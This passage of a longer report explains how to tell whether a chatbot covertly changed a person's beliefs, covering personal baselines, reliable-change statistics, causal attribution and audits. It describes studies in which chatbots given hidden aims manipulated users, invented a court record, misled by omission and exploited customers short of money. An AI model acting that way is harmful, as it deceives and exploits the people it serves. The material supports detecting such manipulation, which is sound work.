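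AI help with the answers is another risk. If Ana asks a chatbot to tidy up her reasons, it may add arguments or remove doubts, and her baseline will then contain the chatbot's views as well as hers. Letting an AI infer her values from her conversations has a similar problem. *AI and My Values* (2026) tested a chatbot that drew a portrait of each user's values from weeks of casual conversation, then interviewed the users about how they experienced these portraits. The study did not try to measure the AI's predictive accuracy. Since people accept half of the false answers that researchers attribute to them, Ana's feeling that a portrait looks right is weak evidence that it is accurate.

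### Custody and privacy

The company whose chatbot is under suspicion should not hold the only copy of the baseline. It would control evidence against itself, and could delete the record simply by following an ordinary data policy. But the company has reason to distrust a record that only Ana keeps, because she could invent a baseline after deciding to complain.

Leaving a sealed, dated envelope with a lawyer or a trusted friend would largely solve both problems. For a digital copy, Ana can use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code. If she gives the code to someone else on the day she finishes, anyone can later use it to confirm that the file hasn't changed, and the code alone doesn't reveal her answers.

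Secrecy matters because a manipulator could also use the record. Personalisation has so far made chatbots little more persuasive, but a baseline would show which beliefs Ana holds least firmly. In the choice-blindness experiments, participants' confidence averaged 56 to 58 out of 100 for answers whose reversal they accepted, and 70 to 77 for those they corrected. AI models can already roughly predict whose beliefs will change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations, found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 between the belief changes that models predicted and those that occurred.

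A baseline kept on paper in a friend's drawer carries little risk of a leak. A service that stored baselines for millions of people would be much more dangerous, since a thief, an employer or a political campaign could learn what each person doubts and cares about. Asking fewer questions would reduce the harm from a leak but leave more beliefs without a baseline to compare against later.

### A baseline for Ana

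Suppose that Ana had begun four weeks before she first opened the chatbot. She could have followed these steps:

1. Write 30 statements. Twenty cover likely targets, such as "My water company is hiding contamination", "The city should take over the company" and "My neighbours give good advice". Ten are control topics, such as "Cats are cleverer than dogs" and "The old theatre is worth restoring".
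2. Every Sunday evening for four weeks, rate all 30 from 0 to 100 on a new sheet of paper, in a different order each time and without looking at earlier sheets. For each attitude, also rate how sure she is.
3. On the first and last Sundays, complete Schwartz's questionnaire.
4. On the last Sunday, after the ratings, write two or three sentences of reasons for ten of the 20 likely targets, chosen by lot. If those ten later change more than the others, writing the reasons may have contributed.
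5. During the four weeks, keep a short log of whether she drinks tap water, whom she asks for advice and where she donates.
6. Write everything without AI help, seal it in a dated envelope and give it to a friend.
7. Two months later, or sooner if someone becomes worried, repeat the questions on several Sundays under the same conditions. The friend opens the envelope only after she has finished.

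The first four weeks would take Ana perhaps two hours in total. She would then have four ratings of the contamination claim to compare with her later ones, instead of the single rating of 40 she has now.

### Whether anyone keeps such records

No deployed system or study appears to keep lasting personal baselines for detecting AI manipulation. Persuasion experiments record individuals' views beforehand, but mostly to calculate averages over a short period. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, for example, compares people's views before and after one conversation. The weekly surveys in *How AI Companionship Develops* track what people think of a chatbot, but don't record their values in general.

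*Guardian Angels*, a 2026 proposal, comes closer by suggesting that each person have a language model that imitates their values and preferences, partly to protect them against other, increasingly powerful AI systems. The model would keep learning from its user. If a chatbot gradually changed Ana's values, her model might learn the new ones and fail to flag the change, unless she had kept a dated copy from before the change to compare it with.

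## Telling real change from measurement noise

Ana's rise from 40 to 54 is too small to show that her belief changed. On plausible assumptions about how much such ratings vary, more than a third of people whose opinions had not changed would give two answers at least 14 points apart. Repeated ratings can reduce the noise enough to reveal a real change of that size, but no practical number would reveal one as small as the average effect of eight weeks of covert argument.

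### True scores and errors

The usual approach treats every rating as the sum of a true score and an error. Ana's true score is what her average rating would be if she could answer the same question countless times without changing her mind or remembering her answers. The error is the difference between today's rating and that average, which can come from things like a bad mood or a careless reading of the question.

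Reliability is the share of the variation in people's ratings that comes from differences in their true scores. Suppose that ratings of the contamination claim have a standard deviation of 25 among the company's customers and a reliability of 0.80. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 625. True differences between customers account for 80% of that, or 500, and errors account for the other 125. The square root of 125 is 11.2, which is the typical size of the error in one rating. Statisticians call this the standard error of measurement:

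standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 25 × √0.20 ≈ 11.2

The difference between two ratings includes the measurement error of both. If those errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 11.2, or 15.8.

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, used this quantity to judge whether individual psychotherapy patients had changed. Their reliable change index is:

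reliable change index = (second score − first score) ÷ standard error of the difference

If nothing has changed and the errors follow a bell curve, the index will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. In an invented example, a patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a measure with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. Dividing the 15-point rise by the standard error of the difference, 4.74, gives an index of 3.16, so noise is unlikely to explain the rise.

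Ana's rise is almost as large in points, but ratings on her scale vary much more. Her index is 14 ÷ 15.8, or 0.89, and she would need a change of 31 points to reach 1.96. The 95% confidence interval for her true change runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 45, so her two ratings aren't enough to show that the chatbot changed her mind or to rule out a large change.

Ana's threshold depends on the assumed figures, and would be 25 points if the standard deviation were 20. A reliability of 0.80 may be slightly high for a single question, since *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* found that on average 76% of the variation in answers to questions about political issues was valid and 23% was random error. A reliability of 0.76 would raise Ana's threshold to 34 points.

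### Taking more ratings

Averaging several ratings from before and several from after makes the errors partly cancel. With *n* ratings in each average, the standard error of the difference is 15.8 ÷ √*n*.

| Ratings on each side | Change needed to pass the 95% threshold | Chance of detecting a true 14-point change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 points | 14% |
| 4 | 15.5 points | 43% |
| 10 | 9.8 points | 80% |
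| 20 | 6.9 points | 98% |

If the chatbot really had moved Ana by 14 points, she would miss the change about six times out of seven with one rating before and one after. With four Sunday ratings before and four after, she would still miss it more than half the time. With ten before and ten after, she would have an 80% chance of detecting it, the level researchers often aim for.

The number of ratings needed on each side for an 80% chance is:

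*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard error of measurement ÷ true change)²

The 0.84 comes from the choice of 80%. For a 14-point change, the formula gives 10 ratings on each side. The covert arguments about basic income moved people by 0.034 standard deviations on average, which is 0.85 points on Ana's scale. Detecting a change that small in one person would take about 2,700 ratings on each side, which at one a week means 52 years of ratings before Ana opened the chatbot and 52 years after.

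Asking several questions about the same subject can replace some of the repetition. If Ana rated five statements about the company's honesty, and all five measured the same belief with independent errors, the threshold for their average would fall from 31 points to 14 with only one session on each side. But the chatbot may have affected only one of the five, and averaging would then dilute the change.

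A change can also be reliable without being important. Jacobson and Truax give the example of an obesity treatment that makes people lose two pounds. If everyone lost nearly the same amount, the effect would be large by statistical standards but make little difference to anyone's health. With enough ratings, Ana might establish that her suspicion had risen by three points, but she would have little reason to act on it.

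### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the errors in Ana's ratings are independent, but her moods may last for weeks. Suppose that errors one week apart have a correlation of 0.5, those two weeks apart 0.25, and so on. Ten weekly ratings would then be only about as informative as four independent ones. With the same 9.8-point threshold, Ana would get a false alarm about 22% of the time instead of 5%.

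Using the index also means assuming that Ana's answers vary as much as other people's, which she can check against her own baseline. Suppose she had given 36, 43, 39 and 42 on her four Sundays, and her four later ratings were just as steady. Her own error would be about 3 points. Because so few ratings give only a rough estimate of her variability, statisticians would replace the multiplier of 1.96 with about 2.45. Even so, the threshold would fall from 15.5 points to about 5.5, and a rise in her average from 40 to 54 would be clear evidence of change. But she might have been steady only because she remembered the previous Sunday's number and stayed close to it, which would make the noise look smaller than it is and could also hide real change.

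The last assumption is that nothing else was moving Ana's belief. Suppose ordinary life shifts people's true confidence up or down over two months, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The threshold with ten ratings on each side then rises from 9.8 to 13.9 points. More ratings reduce the measurement noise but not the ordinary shift, so even with unlimited ratings, Ana could not attribute a change of less than 9.8 points to anything unusual.

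### How much attitudes change anyway

Panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions over several years, show how much people's answers change without any special influence. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People's first answers also predicted their third answers about as well as their second answers did. If opinions had been changing gradually, the second answers should have been better predictors. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these subjects and answered more or less at random.

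Another explanation is that people have real opinions but single questions measure them badly. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder combined several questions on the same subject into one scale and treated changes between interviews as errors around a settled view. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, also found that answers were more consistent on combined scales than on separate questions. This fits the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because averaging would also increase consistency if only some people had real opinions. The dispute matters for Ana's baseline. If she has never thought about who should own the water company, her rating of a city takeover records almost nothing, and a later change in it would be hard to interpret.

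Kiley and Vaisey's main question was whether people change their minds for good. They used 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each group answered three times over four years. The researchers predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

predicted third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer)

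Here *α* is a constant, *β* measures how consistent people's answers are, and *φ* measures how informative the second answer is relative to the first. If people's answers merely fluctuate around settled views, both earlier answers are equally informative and *φ* is 0.5. If changes last, *φ* moves towards 1. For most of the measures, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of them showed no evidence of lasting change.

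One of the questions was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, or 129, should have given their new answer again the third time, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low. If *x* people changed for good and half of the other 257 − *x* repeated their new answer by chance, then *x* + (257 − *x*) ÷ 2 = 147, so *x* is 37, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

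This method can miss AI influence in two ways. If a chatbot moved everyone the same distance in the same direction, the constant *α* would absorb the change and *φ* would not reveal it. And because the interviews were two years apart, a change in belief that followed a conversation and faded within months would count as temporary fluctuation. Most of the persuasion measured in AI experiments has faded in that way, so the settled answers in these surveys are not evidence that people resist short-term influence.

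Longer studies find more change that lasts, but still not much. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panels to argue that adults keep changing. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) reports that a model of gradual change best fitted 297 of Lersch's 428 questions. The average change was about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would be less than 2 points on Ana's scale.

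Edelmann and colleagues divided up the variation in 609 measures from seven panels in five countries. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of the variation, lasting change within people for 3% to 8%, and error or short-term fluctuation for the remaining 22% to 37%. These results suggest that ordinary drift over two months is small on most subjects, and that noise is a much bigger problem than drift for anyone with only a few ratings.

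### Drift in values

Values also change slowly, although they can be harder to measure. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 seven times over 12 years. They calculated how well people kept their rank on each of nine values, where a correlation of 1 would mean that nobody changed places. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 across the 12 years.

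Most of the instability seems to be noise. The correlation between surveys was 0.532 when they were one year apart and 0.525 when they were three years apart. Real change should build up and lower the correlation further over time, whereas measurement error lowers it about equally at any interval. If the reliability of these scores is roughly 0.53, one measurement before and one after could confirm a change only if it was at least about 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.24 for Ana's contamination rating.

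The questionnaire in Ana's baseline may be more reliable. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. The average correlation between scores was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Since real change can only lower these correlations, the reliability was probably at least 0.77 by then. That would put the threshold at about 1.3 standard deviations or less, which is still a large change in what someone cares about.

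How much drift to expect depends on age. In the Dutch study, the youngest generation's values changed most. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), studied two German panels over 18 and 26 years and found that values kept changing until about age 40. As people got older, they valued helping others, security and tradition more, and success and status less. If Ana is 25, a small move in that direction over several years would be ordinary, but a sharp move the other way within two months would be harder to explain as ageing.

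### Testing many topics at once

Ana's baseline has 20 statements about subjects the chatbot might influence. If none of her beliefs had changed and she tested each one at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the errors are independent. Testing only the statement that moved most doesn't help, because she would have looked at all 20 to choose it.

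The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each statement must pass at 0.25%. With ten ratings on each side, this raises the threshold from 9.8 points to 15.1. Her chance of detecting a true 14-point change falls from 80% to about 41%, and she would need 19 or 20 ratings on each side to get back to 80%. The Holm method is slightly less strict. It applies the full correction to the strongest result and a weaker one to each later result, stopping at the first failure. Velez and colleagues used it on their finding that the covert chatbot seemed more biased and more eager to persuade. Both results narrowly passed the 0.05 limit, with adjusted p-values of 0.049.

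Ana can avoid most of this problem by choosing one main statement before anyone opens the envelope. If her sister became worried because Ana kept talking about contamination, the sister could write down the statement about contamination as the one to test and treat the other 19 as leads for further questions. The family should also choose the formula in advance. *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a later review of Jacobson and Truax's method, notes that there are several ways to calculate reliable change and asks users to report exactly which one they used. Trying several formulas and keeping the one that gives a positive result also amounts to running many tests. A company that screens millions of users would get many false alarms even with a low error rate.

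### When the question changes its meaning

Ana may use the scale differently after two months without changing her mind about the company. Suppose the chatbot has told her about towns where officials hid lead poisoning for years. She might now reserve 90 for cases like those and lower her rating of the company, even though she trusts it no more than before. Or she might start counting a late report as "hiding contamination" when she previously thought the phrase meant falsified results.

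The subject of a question can also change while the wording stays the same. Of Kiley and Vaisey's 183 measures, confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch showed the strongest sign of lasting change. Nearly all of that evidence came from the group interviewed between 2008 and 2012. A new president took office between that group's first two interviews, so people had started rating a different administration. *φ* was 0.95 in that group and 0.57 in the group interviewed from 2010 to 2014, all under one president. Ana's water company could likewise have replaced its management or published a bad test result.

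She could guard against this by also rating a few invented cases whose details stay the same each time. One might describe a company that published an accurate test result three weeks late. If her ratings of that case and of her own company both rise, she may have changed what she counts as hiding contamination. The chatbot could have caused that change too, but it would be a change in her standards, not in what she believes her company did.

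### Extreme starting points and moving baselines

Regression to the mean is most misleading when someone starts a record because of an unusually high or low rating. Jacobson and Truax use a standard formula to estimate a true score from one observed score:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

If customers average 50, Ana's first rating of 40 gives an estimated true score of 42, so regression to the mean alone would explain about 2 points of her 14-point change. Suppose instead that her family starts the record only after a bad evening, when she gives a rating of 90. Her estimated true score is then 82, so her next rating will probably be about 8 points lower even if nobody does anything, and the family may credit the drop to whatever they tried in between. Taking several ratings before trying a remedy would reduce this error.

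A rolling baseline has a different weakness, which is that it can miss slow, steady change. It compares each new rating with recent ones, which is reasonable because people's views develop and old records go out of date. Suppose Ana compares each Sunday's rating with the average of the previous four, and her true confidence rises by 1 point a week. Each new rating will be about 2.5 points above her rolling baseline, far below the threshold of 24.5 for that comparison. After a year her confidence will have gone from 40 to 92, but the rise will never have been large enough to trigger an alarm.

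Keeping the original dated baseline and comparing new ratings with both baselines would reveal the rise. As the original gets older, though, the comparison will also pick up more ordinary change. The panel studies suggest this is a minor problem for most adult attitudes over a year or two, but a bigger one for young people's values and for subjects in the news.

### Why a group can show what one person cannot

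Velez and colleagues detected the small average effect of the covert arguments by comparing 2,566 people. Errors in individual answers mostly cancel across a sample that large, so the standard error of their estimate was 0.018 standard deviations. For a single person with one rating before and one after, and a reliability of 0.80, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 standard deviations, about 35 times as large.

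If the covert arguments had moved everyone in the group by exactly 0.034 standard deviations, about one person in 20 would pass the reliable change threshold through noise alone, and the arguments would add only about one more person in every 3,000. The experiment could show that the chatbot had influenced the group, even though almost no individual record would contain a usable sign of it.

Even with a group of this size, a standard test would have missed a true effect of 0.034 about half the time, because the standard error in each of the seven weekly surveys was between 0.017 and 0.020. A nonsignificant result in any one week is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect by then.

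The group comparison also controls for ordinary drift, since news about the economy reached people with and without the covert chatbot. Ana's record has no comparison group, so even 20 ratings before and 20 after could show only that her belief had risen, not what caused the rise.

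## Tracing a change to the AI and to manipulation

Suppose 20 ratings before Ana used the chatbot and 20 after have shown that her suspicion of her water company really rose from 40 to 54. The chatbot could have caused the rise, but so could a newspaper report or her neighbours. If the change were in her values and had taken years, ageing could also explain it. Her suspicion may also have started rising before she used the chatbot. Her tap water turned brown in March, and worry about it may have led her to the chatbot.

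To separate these explanations, an investigator has to estimate what Ana would believe now if she had never used the chatbot. Nobody can observe that, so every method uses a substitute, such as other people, other periods of Ana's life or other topics. Even a convincing estimate would show only that the chatbot changed her mind, but evidence that it manipulated her has to come from the conversations or from tests of the chatbot.

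### From an average effect to one person

Randomised experiments can show what a chatbot does to people on average, but they prove much less about any one user. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates this with an invented trial in which 12% of people with headaches recover without aspirin and 30% recover with it. If Ann has a headache, takes aspirin and recovers, the trial results don't establish exactly how likely it is that the aspirin cured her.

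Of every 100 people like Ann, 30 recover with aspirin, and at most 12 of those would have recovered anyway. The aspirin therefore caused at least 18 of the 30 recoveries, or 60%. The true share could be higher, because aspirin might also keep some people from recovering, and then fewer than 12 of the 30 would have recovered without it. The trial can't rule this out, so the probability that aspirin cured Ann is somewhere between 60% and 100%. The general rule for the lower limit is:

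minimum probability of causation = 1 − (rate without the treatment ÷ rate with the treatment)

If a treatment more than doubles the rate of an outcome, it probably caused the outcome in any given treated person who had it, but a smaller increase isn't enough to tell whether it did.

The covert arguments about basic income had a far smaller effect. If they moved every user by the average of 0.034 standard deviations, and each user gave one rating before and one after, about 2.83% would pass the reliable change threshold in the chatbot's direction, compared with 2.5% through noise alone. From those two percentages alone, an investigator could conclude only that a user who passed the threshold had a 12% to 100% probability of being someone who would not have passed it without the chatbot.

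The answer also depends on what Ana would have done instead. If she would have spent those evenings in an online forum about contaminated water, her suspicion might be at 60 by now, which would mean the chatbot kept it down. A change can also have several causes. Dawid and colleagues point out that smoking and air pollution can both have caused the same man's cancer, so an investigator should ask whether the chatbot was a cause of Ana's change, not whether it was the only cause.

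### Similar users and people who were already changing

These calculations apply to Ana only if she resembles the people in the experiment. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) states this condition formally: whatever led the person to be exposed must be unrelated to how they would have turned out with or without the exposure. Ana probably doesn't meet this condition, because someone who asks a chatbot about contamination every night was probably already more worried than most people. Dawid and colleagues give a similar example, in which an onlooker who sees Ann reach for the aspirin can guess that her headache is unusually bad.

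Data on people who choose for themselves can sometimes help. Suppose that, outside the trial, people who skip aspirin and recover make up 12% of everyone with a headache. The trial found that only 12% would recover without aspirin, so that group already includes everyone who would. This means nobody who chose aspirin would have recovered without it, so Ann's recovery was certainly due to the aspirin. Real data will rarely be so neat, and an investigator would need both an experiment and records of free choices from people like Ana.

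A simpler approach is to compare Ana with neighbours who have the same water company, read the same news and started with similar confidence, but don't use a chatbot. If their confidence rose by 6 points on average over the same two months, the news could explain 6 of Ana's 14 points. The other 8 could come from the chatbot or from anything else that happened only to her. Choosing neighbours of her age would also allow for ageing, but an investigator can't match people on a worry that nobody recorded.

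Her baseline can show whether she was already changing. Ratings of 36, 43, 39 and 42 on the four Sundays before she opened the chatbot would average 40, and so would ratings of 34, 38, 42 and 46. But the second series climbs by 4 points a week, and at that rate it would have passed 54 within another three weeks.

### Periods with and without the chatbot

Ana could also serve as her own comparison. In a withdrawal design, a person stops the suspected influence to see whether the effect disappears, then resumes it to see whether the effect returns. If the dates for stopping and resuming are chosen at random and the effect follows them several times, coincidence is unlikely.

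This works for effects that end soon after the influence does. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that changed how many hostile political posts people saw. While using the feed, people who saw fewer rated their anger about 5 points lower, and people who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Neither difference was significant after the experiment.

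Changes in political views can last longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. One feed showed posts from the accounts they followed in chronological order, and the other showed posts chosen by X's algorithm. Turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off for people who already had it had no significant effect on their views.

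The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts. After it was turned on, 11.7% of users followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning it off left the figure at about 10%, because people kept following the accounts they had found. The difference between the effects of turning it on and off could also come partly from differences between the users, since the algorithmic feed was the default and those on the chronological feed had chosen to leave it. Still, researchers who had tested only turning the algorithm off could have wrongly concluded that it didn't influence political views. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which also turned the algorithm off, found no political effects.

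Ana would face the same problem. If she stopped using the chatbot and her rating stayed at 54, the chatbot might never have influenced her, or its influence might have lasted through arguments she now repeats to herself and a newsletter she still reads. A fall in her rating would be more informative but hard to detect. If her change faded as quickly as the effect of one conversation with GPT-4o, her rating would fall by 8 or 9 points in a month. Even with ten ratings before she stopped and ten after, she could confirm only a fall of 9.8 points or more.

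Ana could avoid the problem by randomising topics instead of periods. She would choose eight pairs of similar topics, toss a coin to pick which topic in each pair to discuss with the chatbot, and rate all sixteen before and after. If the chatbot had no effect, the discussed topic would change more in at least seven of the eight pairs only 3.5% of the time (9 in 256), so chance would be an unlikely explanation for that result. Lasting effects wouldn't spoil this test, because no topic has to return to its starting point. But the test would show only that talking with the chatbot tends to change Ana's beliefs, not that the chatbot caused the earlier change about the water company.

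### Timing against the chat logs

Chat logs have dates, so an investigator can check whether Ana's belief grew stronger before or after the chatbot argued for it. If she typed that the company was hiding something before the chatbot mentioned it, the suspicion was her own, although the chatbot may have strengthened it. If her ratings rose only after the invented court record appeared, and her written reasons then began to cite it, the chatbot becomes a much better explanation for the change.

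A single match in timing is weak evidence. If a jump were equally likely in any of eight weeks, it would fall in the week of the court record one time in eight by chance. Matches on three unrelated beliefs would be much stronger evidence, since all three would happen by chance only once in 512 times. Single weekly ratings are too noisy to date a jump, so Ana would need several ratings on either side of it. A news story in the same week could still explain the match.

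The timing of a change is hard to interpret even with far more data. Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took several months, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

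### What a transcript can and cannot show

A transcript is the most direct evidence of how the chatbot tried to influence Ana, but it is a poor guide to how far her views moved. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, rated a related belief from 0 to 100, and discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim that could harm the user, such as selling risky investments or making the user dependent on it. Others had a hidden aim meant to help the user, or no hidden aim. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful aim.

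The researchers then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores, including ratings of how truthful the chatbot was and whether it used manipulative tactics, barely correlated with the size of the belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Noise in the belief ratings would weaken any correlation, but it can't fully explain these results, because AI models asked to predict the change directly did much better on the same conversations.

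Those predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its predictions were still off by 14 points on average, as much as Ana's entire change. GPT-4o slightly underestimated how far people would move, while Gemini and Llama overestimated it. All the ratings came right after the conversation, so the study can't show whether transcripts predict lasting change any better.

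In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the link between manipulation and influence depended on the tactic and the subject. Disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more belief change, but appeals to fear and guilt were not. No tactic was significantly associated with what people then did, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

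The results also varied by subject. When participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, telling the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening the views they already leaned towards. In conversations about health supplements, the model without that instruction was worse than the information cards at strengthening such views. A test on one subject is therefore a poor guide to another, and King cautions that behaviour in these experiments may not predict behaviour outside them.

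So a transcript can support the claim that the chatbot used improper means, but counting its tactics can't establish that they worked. Even evidence about the steps between a possible cause and an effect may not settle whether one caused the other. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) calculated how far such evidence can narrow the range for the probability of causation, and found that the narrowing can be modest even under ideal conditions.

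### Misleading people with true statements

Checking the chatbot's claims would expose an invented court record, but a chatbot can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose it truthfully tells Ana that her company was late publishing three test results last year, but leaves out that the company published 400 others on time and that all three late results were within the legal limit. A fact-checker who checks each sentence will find no errors, because the false impression comes from what the chatbot left out.

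In the Google DeepMind study, even the version of the model told not to deceive anyone changed more beliefs about policy and investments than the cards did. This suggests that a chatbot banned from making false statements would still have plenty of influence, though some of what the model said may have been false.

To detect a misleading selection of facts, an investigator needs some idea of what a fair answer would have included, and people will disagree about that on political subjects. One practical standard is the same model's answer when nobody has told it to argue for a side.

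### Signs of harm in real conversations

The best figures on how often ordinary conversations show such problems come from Sharma and colleagues, who used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 0.076%, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations among them.

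They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened:

| Type of harm | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| The user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| The user made a value judgement that was not their own | none found | 0 |

Many people who had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to partners or relatives, regretted it. Some said the message hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most people who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them, even when they had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

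These rates are probably too low, because the method detects harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell the chatbot. The zero for value judgements is especially weak evidence, since a person whose values have shifted may not notice. However, classifier errors could inflate the rates. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%.

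The study also treated each conversation separately to protect users' privacy. Ana's two months of nightly chats would appear as about 60 unrelated conversations, each perhaps only mildly flattering. The researchers couldn't have seen her confidence rise from one to the next, or checked what she believed before the first.

### Why users' own reports are weak evidence

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values, and the researchers identified those cases partly by signs of regret.

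Experiments with hidden motives have had similar results. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, AI advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful. The covert chatbot in the eight-week basic-income experiment made users only slightly more suspicious.

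People can also blame an AI for a change it didn't cause. If Ana falls out with her neighbours over the water company, she may blame the chatbot for a suspicion she had before she used it. Her account is still useful, because she may remember a particular claim or evening that an investigator can look up in the logs.

### Auditing the chatbot

An audit tests the chatbot instead of the person. Auditors ask it the same questions many times, changing one thing at a time, and compare the answers. This can reveal an attempt to influence people even without a baseline for any user.

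In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 to look for changes over time. Some questions had answers that should not have depended on the campaign, so a change in those answers probably came from the model and not from the news. The answers sometimes drifted and sometimes shifted abruptly, and some of the shifts matched no announced update. Most of the changes were mild, but they persisted across questions.

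Cen and colleagues also added details about the user, such as "I am a Democrat", and every model they analysed changed its answers to some extent. The changes could be manipulation or just tailoring meant to make the answers relevant, so auditors have to read the answers as well as count the differences. Auditors also have to start early, because they can't question a version of a chatbot after its maker has withdrawn it.

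Auditors usually test a model through its API, the interface for software developers, which may not behave like the product Ana uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that identical questions can get different answers in people's own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, because those services adapt to each user. To get around this, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) had real users paste the same questions into new chats in their own accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used invented accounts run by AI agents, and varied who the user appeared to be separately from how they behaved. That study tested recommendation systems, but the same approach could work for chatbots.

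Ana could run a small version herself by asking about the water company ten times in her own account and ten times in a new one. If the chatbot keeps hinting at a cover-up only in her own account, it is adapting to her. But it may just be repeating her suspicions back to her, without any plan to manipulate her.

Jiang and colleagues designed an audit for cases where the manipulation is planned. They studied assistants on business websites, which businesses can give a goal that customers never see. In one example, a customer who is short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

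They repeated this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions, each time setting the goal to the option the model had not recommended. Nine openly available models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies without a goal and in 54.1% with one. To test whether the models targeted weakness, the researchers compared customers who said money was tight with otherwise identical customers who said it wasn't an issue. With the goal, models more often used the customer's situation to push the option, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who were short of money. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in no more than 2.1% of replies.

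An outsider can't remove a company's instructions to see what its assistant would otherwise recommend, so Jiang and colleagues also trained programs to recognise exploitation from the reply alone. The programs were right 79% of the time, while general-purpose AI models without special training averaged at most 62%. Half of the test replies were exploitative, but far fewer would be in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The programs also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

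Working out who was responsible was even harder, because models sometimes push an option without being instructed to. When the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, a program shown two pushes, only one of which came from a goal, picked the right one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. A regulator or court that can demand the company's instructions could read them instead.

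## The dispute over coercive persuasion and its lessons for proof

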